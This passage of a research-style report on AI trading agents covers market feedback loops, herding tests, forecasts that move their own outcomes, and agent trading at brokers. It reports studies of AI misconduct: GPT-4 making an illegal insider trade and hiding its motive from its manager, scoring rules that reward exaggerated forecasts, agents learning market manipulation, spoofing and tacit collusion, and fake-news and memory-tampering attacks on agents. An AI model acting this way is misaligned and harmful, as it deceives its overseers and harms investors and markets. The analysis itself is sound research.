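These results depend heavily on how orders are assumed to move prices. Kohli used the square-root rule, under which each additional sale moves the price less than the one before, so the loop limits itself. With impact proportional to order size and risk rules on every account, the worst-case fall reached 10.5% when agents managed 20% of the market. Kohli also left out traders who might anticipate the selling. They could buy the cheap shares, or sell ahead of the agents and make the fall worse.

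### When does it matter that clients share a model?

One provider accounted for 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. If clients are spread across models in proportion to each provider's share of use, their agents' opinions are equivalent to those of about 2.0 independent investors, however many clients there are. Perfect variety among providers would raise this only to 3.5. The calculation takes its correlation between models from Ross and colleagues, so it doesn't independently confirm their result.

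Even so, market-wide selling in Kohli's simulation did not increase when more clients shared a model. An agent that prefers one stock to another buys the first and sells the second, which hardly moves the market as a whole. Ross and colleagues studied a market with only one asset, so a shared opinion could only move the whole market.

Sharing a model did matter when one provider's model went wrong. To simulate a model that had misread the news or been fed tampered data, Kohli made agents too pessimistic for five days and measured how far the market fell.

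| Who received the false signal | Share of agents affected | Largest fall in the market |
|---|---|---|
| The biggest provider, at consumer shares | 80% | 1.05% |
| The biggest provider, at business shares | 40% | 0.67% |
| One of ten equal providers | 10% | 0.19% |
| Every provider, at consumer shares | 100% | 1.22% |
| Every provider, with ten equal providers | 100% | 1.28% |

Using a variety of models limited the damage from an error in one of them, but did not protect against a false signal that all of them received.

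Kohli also argues that shared models cause crowding, in which many clients buy or sell the same shares at the same time. Crowding would matter more for a company like Halden than for the market. The evidence for this claim is weaker. Agents with stronger opinions moved the prices of individual shares further, but spreading clients over more providers reduced those moves by at most 5%.

### LLMs that ignored the crowd

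The best-known contrary evidence is the Federal Reserve study by Hansen and Lee, which repeated a 2009 experiment on 32 finance professionals in London. The asset in the experiment is worth either 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Each trader sees the earlier trades and gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time.

In one version, traders always do best by following their own signal. The professionals did so in 46% of decisions, and four LLMs did so in 61% on average. The LLMs never followed the crowd against their own signal, though they sometimes traded against both.

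In another version, the price reacts too slowly to trades, so following the crowd can be profitable. The LLMs followed their own signals 97% of the time, compared with 51% for the professionals, and still never herded. Herding would have been more profitable in 37% of the LLMs' decisions.

The LLMs' explanations suggest why they resisted herding. After four purchases and one sale, the price was 62, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet calculated that the asset was worth 70 with a good signal and 30 with a bad one. It had left out what the earlier purchases revealed about other traders' signals. The correct values were 96 and 83, both above the price, so buying was right either way. Several LLMs made this same mistake, so their resistance to herding was partly another kind of correlated error.

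Hansen and Lee told the LLMs when herding was profitable. The LLMs then herded in 47% of decisions, and their average earnings roughly quadrupled. A profit-seeking fund has a reason to give its agents similar advice.

The colours of the signals also mattered. Originally, white meant good and blue meant bad. When red meant good and green meant bad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, even though the instructions clearly stated what each colour meant. Any number of agents running on that model would have made the same mistake without copying anyone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not affected, so newer models may avoid this error.

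A more basic limit is that the experiment gives each trader a separate signal. Haoyang Liu, who discussed Hansen and Lee's work at a central-bank conference, pointed out that nearly all the information available to AI is public, and asked what would count as private information for an AI agent outside the laboratory. Hansen and Lee also warn that if investors use AI to decide whether news is good or bad, as System A does with a headline, their signals could become more alike.

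LLMs are also less independent when their input includes an opinion. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) cites a test in which models copied analysts' ratings that appeared in their prompts. A model that isn't swayed by a list of past trades may still follow a confident analyst.

### Investors deciding whether to leave a fund

Agents running on the same model can also disagree. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) studies a fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom must choose between withdrawing 1 now and staying. The fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to pay out 1, and the investors who stay bear the cost.

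Everyone should withdraw if the fund's investments do badly enough and stay if they do well enough. In between, the right choice depends on what the other investors do, as in Merton's bank run. At a performance level of 0.6, for example, an investor who stays gets 1.20 if nobody else withdraws, exactly 1 if 20 others do, and about 0.79 if all 29 others do.

Thirty copies of the LLM DeepSeek R1 received identical prompts, with the randomness setting at zero. In the range where the choice depends on what others do, some withdrew and others stayed. According to their written reasoning, they chose differently because some expected the others to stay, some expected a rush to withdraw, and some treated both as equally likely. The researchers attribute the differences to tiny numerical variations between runs, which could change the model's conclusion because several lines of reasoning were equally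 defensible.

The researchers also tested Q-learning, a simpler method in which a program keeps a running score for each action and learns by trial and error. These programs coordinated well, all withdrawing when the performance level was below about 0.56 and all staying when it was above.

Their coordination became harmful when the fund could go bust. In this version, an investor who stays usually gets a higher return but sometimes gets nothing, and the average return is the same as before. The LLMs compared averages and behaved as they had without the risk. The Q-learning programs learned to withdraw far too often, even at levels where staying was better whatever the others did.

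Every payoff of zero cuts a program's score for staying by a tenth. At a level of 0.8, staying is worth 1.6 on average if everyone stays. If the score starts at 1.6 and the fund fails five times in a row, it falls to 0.94, which is below the certain 1 from withdrawing. Such a run is rare, but the programs play 500,000 rounds. Once a program's score for staying falls below its score for withdrawing, it seldom stays again, so the low score is rarely corrected. All the programs that stayed receive the zero in the same round, so their scores fall together. The programs can therefore make correlated errors without sharing a language model or a text, because they share a learning rule and the same bad luck.

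The LLMs' disagreement was also unstable. When each investor received a slightly different private estimate of the fund's performance, all 30 LLMs settled on the same belief, that others would withdraw if their estimates fell below some threshold. At a level of 0.55, 16 withdrew and 14 stayed. Anand and colleagues show that this closely matched the theory, so the shared reasoning was sound. But the LLMs' decisions now differed only because their estimates did, and investors who buy their estimates from the same news analytics firm would differ much less.

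### Telling the causes apart in real trading

If funds trade alike because they share a model, their trades should diverge when that model goes offline. Xiaoxue He found that stocks moved together less during ChatGPT outages, which fits this explanation, though the finding concerns retail investors. If the cause is shared inputs, funds using different models should react alike to the same false story, and an outage at one AI company would change little. If the cause is shared risk rules, funds that disagreed the day before should sell together after volatility rises, with or without news.

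Agreement in calm markets may be a poor guide to agreement in a crisis. *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (2026) points out that two systems can make similar forecasts for a while by chance, or because they have had similar recent experience, even if they describe the market differently. It proposes a test that compares groups of simulated agents whose forecasts agree equally often but whose internal descriptions of the market differ. A supervisor would worry more about agents that usually disagree but share a description of the market, and so start to agree under stress.

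Economists' standard measure of herding among fund managers tests whether they buy or sell the same share together more often than they would by chance. None of the studies covered by *AI Agent Observability in Finance* applies it to AI agents trading in live markets. The values of c reported so far come from quiz questions and invented scenarios, and nobody has measured c for agents that trade real money.

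## How can a forecaster be judged when its own trades move the outcome?

People usually judge a forecaster by comparing forecasts with outcomes. This works for the weather, because forecasts don't affect whether it rains. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), most research on scoring forecasts assumes that the forecaster can't influence the event, an assumption McCarthy spelled out in 1956.

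System A breaks this assumption. It forecast a rise in Halden Pumps and bought, and its buying moved the price from 100 to 100.50. Anyone who checked only the direction of the next price move would mark the forecast correct. But A would have scored just as well by tossing a coin, buying on heads and selling on tails.

Profit is harder to fake. If A paid 100.25 on average while pushing the price up to 100.50, selling those shares would push the price back down, and A would get about 100.25 for them, minus the spread. Until it sells, though, its accounts show a gain because the shares are priced at 100.50. A can also make a real profit despite being wrong about Halden, if System B and the readers of the news story buy the shares from it at the higher price.

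*Ponzi Funds* (van der Beck, Bouchaud and Villamaina, 2024) measures how investors' purchases can inflate their own track records, using data on 1,868 US exchange-traded funds from 2019 to 2024. A fund that receives new money usually buys more of what it already holds, which raises the price of those holdings and therefore the fund's own return. In one fund, the holdings were worth 20 times their daily trading volume, so an inflow of 1% meant buying a fifth of a day's volume.

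The researchers estimated how much of each fund's return came from its own buying. Investors responded to this self-inflated part almost exactly as strongly as to the rest of the return, although about half of the initial price impact disappeared within 5 to 10 days. The study covers fund investors, not AI systems, but a program that chose between trading models by their recent returns would make the same mistake unless it corrected for price impact.

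### What a backtest leaves out

*How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (2019) points out that a simple backtest assumes a trade would not have changed later prices, whereas a live record includes the effect of the forecaster's own trades. If the Halden episode were replayed without A's order, the shares would stay near 100, System B would have no rise to follow, and the news site would have nothing to report. This replay would be a fair test of A's forecast, but it couldn't show the feedback loop that A's order started.

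The omission hardly matters for a small account. In the synthetic market of *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, a $100,000 account held at most about 350 shares of a stock, against a volume of around a million shares per time step, so its price impact was well below one basis point. The omission matters when a firm uses the results to justify trading a thousand times as much.

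A simulator that reacts to orders should do better. In *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five AI models that generate an order book's message stream. The researchers inserted a series of orders and compared the result with a control run in which the model received no information about those orders. Prices responded to the orders for every model and stock, but the response did not fade afterwards. In real markets, about half of the impact has faded after a period ten times as long as the order took to complete. An agent trained in one of these simulators could therefore learn that its purchases raise prices permanently.

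### How many models can learn the same error

*The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis* (Simonian, 2026), a report for the CFA Institute, describes how a false pattern can come to look real. If an investor tests 10,000 worthless signals and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, about 500 will pass. Other investors who search similar data with similar tools will find many of the same ones. When they all trade on a false pattern, their orders move prices and temporarily make it true.

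Suppose that, by chance, a company's shares rose by an average of 0.3% on days when a headline about it contained the word "review". Fifty funds train models on this history and start buying whenever they see the word. Shares now rise on those days because the funds are buying them. The next year's data contain the pattern again, and retraining makes the models rely on it more.

Whether retraining confirms the error depends on the period over which the model measures returns. A return from the headline to the close of trading includes the rise the funds caused but not the later fall. A return over the following month includes both, so the pattern largely disappears. A return that starts after the other funds have bought may even be negative, because their buying on the same forecast has already raised the price.

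Simonian supports this account with reasoning, invented examples and simulated curves, not trading data. Simonian also accepts that prices can't drift indefinitely far from value, because companies eventually pay out cash, get taken over or close. Developers keep updating their LLMs, so by the time a fund has enough data to test a signal, the model that produced it may no longer exist.

Simulations show that when a model is retrained, its predictions can come to include the effects of its own decisions. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a recommendation system that starts out unbiased, but each of its decisions shifts the probability of the outcome by 20% in the direction of the decision. After about 10,000 rounds, its predictions are about 0.2 above the underlying preferences of one group of users and 0.2 below those of another. The predictions match the outcomes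 the system helped cause, so a check against those outcomes would find no error.

Researchers have measured parts of such a loop in the housing market. Zillow, a US property website, publishes computer estimates of home values. In *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, Malik and Manzoor (2023) used changes to Zillow's algorithm to estimate that a $10,000 increase in Zillow's value for a home raises its expected sale price by $1,500. They also found that a higher sale price raises Zillow's values for similar homes nearby.

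When Zillow's estimates pull sale prices toward them, the estimates look more accurate than they are. If a home would otherwise sell for $400,000 and Zillow's estimate is $440,000, the home sells for $406,000, so the estimate appears to be off by $34,000 instead of $40,000. In Malik and Manzoor's model, the smaller measured error raises the algorithm's reported confidence, so sellers rely on it more, which shrinks the measured error further. Errors about individual homes still fade over time in the model, but the algorithm's overconfidence grows. Malik and Manzoor stress that their data support the model's assumptions but don't confirm that this spiral happens.

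### The competence illusion

Meng and Chen describe a similar spiral in investment firms and call it the competence illusion. In their model, a firm gives more weight to AI whenever AI has been more accurate than its human analysts. Part of that accuracy comes from AI trades that moved prices towards the forecasts. The analysts then get less practice and their accuracy falls, so the gap widens and the firm relies on AI even more.

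The comparison is unfair to an analyst who correctly valued Halden at 100, because the firm scores that judgement against a price of 100.50 that System A helped set. Traders already rely more on scores that have recently worked, so firms would plausibly respond in this way. But Meng and Chen derived the inflated accuracy from a model and did not measure it. They based their assumption that skills decay on research into memory and airline pilots. Their own evidence comes from the wording of investment advisers, who wrote more about relying on AI, relative to human judgement, when they had used it for longer. To test whether accuracy is inflated, someone would have to measure the accuracy of AI forecasts with and without the effect of AI trades.

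### Counting one's own order as a second opinion

A prediction market trades contracts that pay 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so people often read the price as a probability. Suppose a contract trades at 0.40 and System A's own estimate is 0.60. System A treats the price as other people's opinion and averages the two numbers to get 0.50. Averaging is a reasonable way to combine two independent estimates.

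But the market is thin, with few waiting orders, and A buys until the price reaches 0.50. When A next reads the price, it averages 0.50 with its own 0.60, gets 0.55 and buys again. The price then rises to 0.575, then 0.5875, and approaches 0.60. A has learned nothing new, yet the other traders' opinion no longer influences its belief, and the market now seems to agree with A.

A backtest could easily miss this. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) tests trading agents by replaying recorded order books from real prediction markets and does not explicitly model strategic interaction with other agents. If the recorded price stays at 0.40 whatever A does, A's average stays at 0.50 and its method looks sound.

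Prediction markets have one advantage over share prices as a test, which is that their contracts eventually pay out according to a real event that trading often can't affect. When it can't, it is fair to score A against the event, but not against the market's closing price. The scorer needs many events, though, because a single one is weak evidence of whether 0.50 or 0.60 was the better estimate.

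### A scoring rule that rewards exaggeration

Even a real event is not a fair test of a forecast that changes the event's probability. A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. It is "proper" if forecasters who can't affect the outcome get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Squared error is one example. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when the forecast does affect the outcome.

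Under one definition, a report is honest if it equals the probability the forecaster expects to hold once the report is out. Suppose an AI system publishes a probability q that Halden's shares will close above 102 on Friday. Traders act on it, and the true probability becomes p = 0.2 + 0.75q. An honest report must satisfy q = 0.2 + 0.75q, so the only honest report is q = 0.8.

The expected squared error is

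p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right measures how uncertain the event is, and the second measures how far the report is from the true probability.

| Report (q) | True probability (p) | Loss from uncertainty | Loss from misreporting | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.875 | 0.109 | 0.001 | 0.11 |
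| 1 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |

A report of 1 exaggerates, because the event still has a 5% chance of not happening. The exaggeration adds only 0.0025 to the expected loss, while the more predictable outcome reduces it by 0.1125, so the total is less than a third of the honest report's expected loss. In a linear example like this, the best report is always 0 or 1 if each unit of q moves p by more than 0.5. For the biased coin described earlier, each unit of q moved p by only 0.3, so the best report was a milder exaggeration.

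Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule in at least some cases. If outcomes respond to reports in a smooth, randomly chosen way, the best-scoring report is almost never honest. In their simulations of 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring report differed from the true probabilities by 0.10 on average, measured as the straight-line distance between the two sets of probabilities.

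For yes-or-no events, some scoring rules bring the forecaster's best report arbitrarily close to an honest one, provided its influence on the outcome has a known limit. But these rules make accuracy matter vastly more at some probabilities than at others. A human expert might lose millions of dollars for an error near two-thirds and a few cents for the same error near one-half. With three or more outcomes, such as a price falling, staying level or rising, no proper rule can guarantee reports arbitrarily close to honest ones. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) showed that proper rules can reward manipulation of yes-or-no events, and proposed a simple class of rules that discourages it in a model with audits.

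The repeated retraining described earlier doesn't reward exaggeration, because each update treats the latest outcomes as fixed. In the Halden example, it leads to 0.8.

But an honest forecaster can still have a lot of influence. In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and 10%, 60% and 90% are all honest reports. When the AI is repeatedly retrained with their formula, its forecast ends at 10% if it starts a little below 60%, and at 90% if it starts a little above. Both final forecasts are accurate, so the bank's risk of a run depends on where the forecast started.

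These results show what a forecaster could gain by exaggerating. Oesterheld and colleagues did not test whether any trading system actually exaggerates. A system that never learns from the effect of its reports might not discover that it can gain this way.

### Recording forecasts without trading on them

The simplest way to separate foresight from influence is to record a timestamped forecast, keep it private and not trade on it. If the price still moves as predicted, the firm's own order can't be the reason. However, the firm gives up the profit it would have made on good forecasts. Making very small trades gives up less profit and still has little influence, since a $100,000 account barely moves the price of a heavily traded stock.

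Leaving some forecasts untraded doesn't remove the effect of other traders who use the same model. If fifty other funds read the headline the same way and buy, Halden's price rises whether or not System A trades, and A's untraded forecast looks like foresight. The firm also needs a fixed rule for choosing which forecasts to leave untraded. If staff hold back only the doubtful ones, the test will make the system look worse than it is.

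### Withholding trades at random

A firm can avoid selection bias by having the system make its forecasts as usual and then choosing at random which ones to trade on. If prices rise by 0.50% on average after the forecasts it trades on and by 0.10% after the others, the firm's own trades account for about 0.40 percentage points of the rise.

Ordinary trading records can't provide this comparison. *Market Impact Estimation via Causal Foundation Models* (Thumm and Chen, 2026) defines a trade's impact as the actual price minus what the price would have been without the trade. Nobody sees the second price because, as Wang puts it, each trading day happens once. Informed traders also buy when they expect a rise, so a simple estimate can count rises that would have happened anyway as effects of their orders. In Thumm and Chen's synthetic market, the standard estimate ranged from 43% too low to 68%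 too high, depending on how strongly hidden information moved the price. A random draw is unrelated to that information, so it removes this source of error.

The main drawbacks are again lost profit and the time needed to collect enough cases. If a stock typically moves 2% a day, detecting an influence of 0.40 percentage points takes about 200 traded and 200 untraded forecasts. Detecting 0.10 points takes about 3,200 of each, and more if the stocks tend to move together. Delaying orders at random costs less than cancelling them, but it only shows what the price does during the delay. *Adaptive Execution* (2012) notes that a trader may also need to place some orders just to learn about price impact.

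A randomized test within one firm doesn't measure the effect of other firms using the same model. Only the model's provider could withhold its forecasts from many users at random, which would be a planned version of the ChatGPT outages. *Diffusive Market Impact* (2026) argues that a lasting change in how people trade should also change the market's response, so an impact measured while a firm trades a little may not hold once it trades a lot.

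### Checking whether the price falls back

If a purchase pushed the price up without good reason, the price should later fall back. A forecaster can check for this by keeping records and waiting, without skipping any trades, but it is hard to know how much reversal to expect.

Bucci, Benzaquen and colleagues (2019), in *Slow decay of impact in equity markets*, studied more than 8 million large orders from institutional investors. About two-thirds of the peak impact remained at the end of the day, and after about 50 days it seemed to level off at about a third of the peak. Brokmann, Sérié and colleagues (2014), in an earlier paper with the same main title, found that impact fell almost to zero in about ten days.

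Brokmann and colleagues studied 1.6 million orders from one investment firm, along with the daily forecasts behind them. At first, the price seemed to stay up after the firm's purchases, mostly because the firm often bought the same stock again over the next few days. After removing the effect of those repeated orders, and then of the forecasts, they found that the price declined after a purchase. Someone who checked for a reversal using only prices would have mistaken the effect of this continued buying for a correct forecast.

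The other problem is that noise makes reversals hard to measure. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) explains that the variance of the price grows in proportion to the time since the order ended. Measuring a reversal over 50 days therefore takes about 50 times as many orders as measuring one of the same size over a single day. The price can also fall because of unrelated bad news, so a single reversal is weak evidence about a forecast.

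The check is also least useful when the loop is strongest. If many funds keep valuing Halden at 102 and buy whenever the price dips, the price may stay near 102 for months. It might also stay there because cheaper capital made Halden a better company. The forecast would then have come true for a reason that didn't exist when A made it.

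## What are the risks when AI agents trade without approval for each decision?

A person who had to approve System A's first order might have read Halden's announcement, seen that it promised no bigger dividend, and stopped the loop before the price moved. Trading programs have placed orders without such approval for decades, but most followed rules that people had written. Ordinary investors can now let an LLM read the news, form its own view and decide what to buy without their approval.

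### Which agents trade with real money?

The biggest launch so far is at Robinhood, an American broker with roughly 29 million customers. On 27 May 2026, Robinhood (2026) opened its platform to customers' own AI agents, which could trade shares with whatever money the customer put in a separate account. On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) announced an in-app agent for people with no technical knowledge. The customer approves each trade by default but can switch approval off. PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) points out that the customer bears any losses either way.

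By then customers had opened more than 150,000 accounts for agents, and the agents were using Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, calls these uses transactions, but that would mean about 200 trades a day for every account, so most are probably requests for prices and other data. Neither number shows how much money the agents manage or how many of them trade without approval.

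Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* lists firms with similar services, including Webull, Public.com, eToro and Coinbase, which announced its own in June. It found none at older brokers such as Schwab. LLMs also trade live in cryptocurrency, where the 3,505 accounts described earlier held their users' own money.

Public contests involve much smaller sums. For the first season of Alpha Arena, which ran from 18 October to 3 November 2025, the research firm Nof1 gave six LLMs $10,000 each to trade on the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid. The models traded with no human intervention, according to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports that Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489, while the other four lost between 42% and 59%. The combined value of the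 six accounts fell from $60,000 to about $42,300. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* gives a higher figure for the worst loss, more than 62% for GPT-5.

The orders were real, but a single 17-day run per model is almost no evidence of which model trades best. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* also reports that the models' stated confidence in each trade did not correspond to their performance.

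Clear public examples of funds that let LLMs trade without approval are hard to find. Wallstreetcn's *关掉“古法研究型”后，他用AI Agent做了一家“AI时代对冲基金”* profiles Bracket22, where Brian Kelly trades his own money with the help of four agents but makes the final decision himself. One agent tests strategies, one studies charts, one criticizes the resulting ideas and one coordinates the others. Kelly puts the cost at $30,000 to $40,000 a year, compared with about $5 million for his previous fund. He has not disclosed any returns.

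Most of the published evidence on LLMs in prediction markets comes from tests. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a test on live prices in which GPT-4.1 had the best return on shares but lost more than 30% on prediction markets because it overreacted. In another test, every model was overconfident about questions from a prediction market. It is unclear how much live trading LLMs do in these markets. Some of the markets record every trade on a public blockchain, but the record doesn't show whether a person, a simple program or an LLM chose the trade.

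### What approval can catch

At Halden, the news story about System A's purchase appeared an hour after the purchase. If A had needed its owner's approval, the owner would have looked at the headline before A bought anything and before there was a purchase to report. An owner who only checks the account in the evening finds a favourable headline, a higher price and a supportive story, and has to work out that all three came from one guess.

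Approval helps only if the owner checks something other than the agent's explanation. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes an experiment in which GPT-4 played a trader under pressure and received inside information. In most runs it made the illegal trade, and it usually hid its motive in reports to its manager. GPT-4 is an old model, but a much newer model's visible reasoning also differed from its internal reasoning in one test during Alpha Arena.

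Approving each trade is also hardest when the agent trades often. Robinhood plans a feature called Loops, which repeats a standing instruction around the clock, such as looking for opportunities overnight. Someone who uses it probably won't want to wake up at night to approve a trade. In its terms for agent trading, Robinhood warns that AI-driven strategies can move quickly and be hard to monitor or stop in real time.

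The data these agents receive make the loop easier to start. Robinhood's customers can subscribe to feeds for their agents, including one that tracks emerging stories on social media about thousands of US stocks. A feed like this would pick up "Halden shares climb on dividend hopes" almost immediately. Robinhood is also offering one of OpenAI's cheaper models free until the end of 2026, so many agents may run on that model and make the same errors.

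False stories reach agents' decisions fairly often in tests. In one test described in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, researchers wrote fake financial news and refined it based on the agent's reactions. About 69% of the fake items reached the agent's decision, and 26.7% changed the trade. These items were designed to deceive, so ordinary false reports would probably affect agents less often.

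### Beliefs that outlast their source

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a hypothetical agent that reads a falsified headline, "NVDA upgraded", on Day 1. The agent stores the belief that the chip company Nvidia has a positive outlook. Because of that belief, it buys 2,000 shares on Day 3 and another 1,000 on Day 5. A loss on Day 9 finally leads to a review.

If the news service had withdrawn the headline on Day 2, the agent could still have made both purchases, because it was no longer relying on the headline. An owner who had to approve the Day 5 order might have seen only "positive outlook" as the reason. Some systems write updated beliefs into the memories of other agents, which may never have received the original headline.

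In a test called TradeTrap, tampering with an agent's record of its own state led to a 61% loss that the system's risk controls failed to stop. False memories also persisted from one session to the next. In a different test, on a team of agents, the median loss from a successful attack was zero, so a firm that investigates only after losing money would miss many corrupted decisions.

The researchers introduced these faults deliberately. We don't know how often an agent turns an accidental misreading, like System A's, into a lasting belief.

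### The same $10,000 in a deep and a thin market

Many small cryptocurrency tokens trade against an automated pool instead of an order book. The pool holds dollars and tokens, and the price of a token is the number of dollars divided by the number of tokens. A buyer puts in dollars and takes out tokens, and a formula keeps the product of the pool's dollars and tokens constant. If a purchase raises the dollars in the pool by a fraction *d*, it multiplies the dollars by 1 + *d* and divides the tokens by 1 + *d*, so the price is (1 + *d*)² times as high.

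The table shows what happens, before fees, when an agent spends $10,000.

| | Deep pool | Thin pool |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars in the pool beforehand | $50 million | $50,000 |
| Rise in price | 0.04% | 44% |
| Value of the agent's tokens at the new price | $10,002 | $12,000 |

In the thin pool, the agent's next prompt would show that the token is up 44% and that its position has gained 20%. Both figures are accurate, but the agent's own buying caused them. If it sold its tokens, the price would return to where it started and the agent would get back only its $10,000. An agent that treats rising prices and past profits as reasons to buy would buy more instead.

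The purchase also increases the paper value of everyone else's tokens. If the thin pool holds a tenth of all the tokens, the $10,000 purchase raises their total market value by $220,000, from $500,000 to $720,000.

Shares in large companies trade in deeper markets, but even their trading can be thin at some hours. Robinhood plans to offer weekend trading in a selection of US shares from early 2027, if regulators allow it, and promotes it as a way to respond to news that breaks on a Saturday. Sterling's 2016 crash happened at a quiet hour. Agents can trade at any hour, so they could account for much of the trading when few people are around to correct them.

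### Agents that can publish as well as trade

An agent with a social media account can write its own story about a rise in a company's shares, whereas System A depended on a journalist noticing that Halden's shares had risen.

The best-known case is Truth Terminal, an LLM that Andy Ayrey set up with an account on the social network X. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. That October an anonymous person created a token called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, inspired by one of Truth Terminal's running jokes, and Truth Terminal promoted it. Supporters sent GOAT to its wallet, so it was promoting a token it held. GOAT's market value passed $1 billion in November and later lost most of that. Buyers had put in far less than $1 billion, because market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, and small purchases can raise the price in a thin pool.

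Ayrey kept some control over the posts and the wallet, so this was more a demonstration of what an AI's publicity can do than a case of unapproved trading. The buyers knew that an AI was promoting the token, and that attracted many of them.

Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, tested whether a trading program would learn to influence the market through social media posts without being told to. The program learned by trial and error in a simulated exchange that replayed real orders for eight US stocks and a fund. Its only reward was the change in its portfolio's value. Besides trading, it could set the tone of posts that an LLM wrote for a simulated social feed, and another trader bought and sold according to the mood of that feed.

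The program made an average profit of about $533 per session when it could only trade and about $803 when it could also post. Byrd concludes that the program learned to manipulate the other trader, although it had no information about what a post was.

But the trader that followed the feed lost only about $2.50 more per session, while the program gained $270 more. Most of the extra profit must have come from luck or from the replayed orders, which couldn't react to the program. Results for a single stock typically varied by nearly $1,900 between sessions. With 180 sessions of each kind, a gap of $270 could be due to chance, though using the same five days for both versions removes some of the noise.

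The profits also come from the same hour of data that the program trained on. When it traded without posting in a later half-hour, it made only about $20 on average. The experiment still shows that a program can be in a position to profit from deception without understanding it. Byrd's earlier work similarly showed that a learning program can learn to place fake orders simply because they are profitable. This is spoofing, the offence that Navinder Singh Sarao admitted.

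### Collusion that nobody arranged

Programs that can't publish anything may still learn to coordinate. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which AI speculators have private information about an asset's value. The speculators use Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that led investors in an earlier experiment to withdraw from a fund too often.

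An invented example shows what two speculators stand to gain. Both know that a share priced at 100 is worth 110. Every 100 shares they buy raises the price by 1, and for simplicity both pay the final price.

| What they do | Shares each buys | Final price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 333 | 106.67 | 1,111 |
| Hold back | 250 | 105 | 1,250 |
| One holds back, the other cheats | 250 and 375 | 106.25 | 938 and 1,406 |

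Two trading programs both do better if they hold back, but each has an incentive to buy more. Human traders would need some kind of agreement to hold back. Dou and colleagues found that the programs, without agreement, communication or intent, earned more than competition would allow.

The trading programs colluded in different ways depending on how much random trading there was. When there was little, an unusually large price move showed that one of them had bought too much. The programs learned to respond by trading aggressively themselves, which made cheating unprofitable. Dou told Knowledge at Wharton that these penalties keep every algorithm from trading too aggressively.

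When there was a lot of random trading, the programs could no longer detect cheating from the price, but profits stayed high because the programs learned poorly. As in the fund experiment, a program that had bad luck with an action seldom tried it again, so it never learned that aggressive orders are usually profitable. Goldstein (2026) calls the punishment of cheats "artificial intelligence" and this learning error "artificial stupidity".

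The harm here is that the price moves too little, whereas in a bubble it rises too far. In the example, it stops at 105 instead of 106.67, further from the true value of 110, so other investors learn less from it. Dou and colleagues also found that liquidity fell.

### A bubble with a planned exit

Q-learning programs react to what has just happened. A second model by the same three researchers covers programs that also plan, by estimating how their present actions will affect later opportunities. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market with three groups: a few informed speculators, trend-following investors who buy after a price rises and sell after it falls, and arbitrageurs who try to correct wrong prices but can't do so fully because their trading is limited.

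In another invented example, a share is worth 100, and every 100 shares bought or sold moves the price by 4. Two speculators each trade 100 shares.

| Step | Price | Average price of the trades |
|---|---|---|
| Speculators buy 200 shares | 100 to 108 | 104 |
| Trend followers buy 200 shares | 108 to 116 | 112 |
| Speculators sell 200 shares | 116 to 108 | 112 |
| Trend followers sell 200 shares | 108 to 100 | 104 |

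The speculators make 8 per share, or 1,600 in total, and the trend followers lose the same amount. If nobody followed the trend, the speculators would buy and sell at the same average price of 104 and make nothing. If the trend followers bought only half as many shares, the speculators would make 4 per share. The speculators' profit is therefore proportional to the positive feedback they set off. They can also do the reverse, pushing a price too low and then buying.

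Coordinating this is harder than holding back. Near the peak, each speculator has an incentive to sell before the others. In the example, the first to sell gets an average of 114 per share, and the other gets 110. The threat of punishment is also weak, because the others can do little to penalise a speculator that sells so early that no large bubble forms. The programs in Dou's simulations overcame both problems with rules based on a series of price triggers, again without communicating. When trend following was strong, they converged on creating bubbles and selling out together.

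Both models produce profits that look like the result of an agreement. In the earlier model, the speculators trade too little and the price moves too slowly towards value. In the later one, the planners trade too much and push the price past value. System B would lose money to the planners because it buys whatever is rising. System A bought Halden as a planner would at the start, but it did so by mistake and had no plan to sell.

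None of these speculators is an LLM. An LLM agent could reach a similar plan more directly, since its training data probably includes descriptions of pump-and-dump schemes, but these simulations don't test that.

### Could a program learn to profit from a crisis?

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system, warned that "models might learn that stress events increase their opportunity to make profit" (The Guardian, *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit*, 2025). They might then act to make such events more likely. The committee added that models could facilitate collusion or manipulation without their human managers intending or knowing it.

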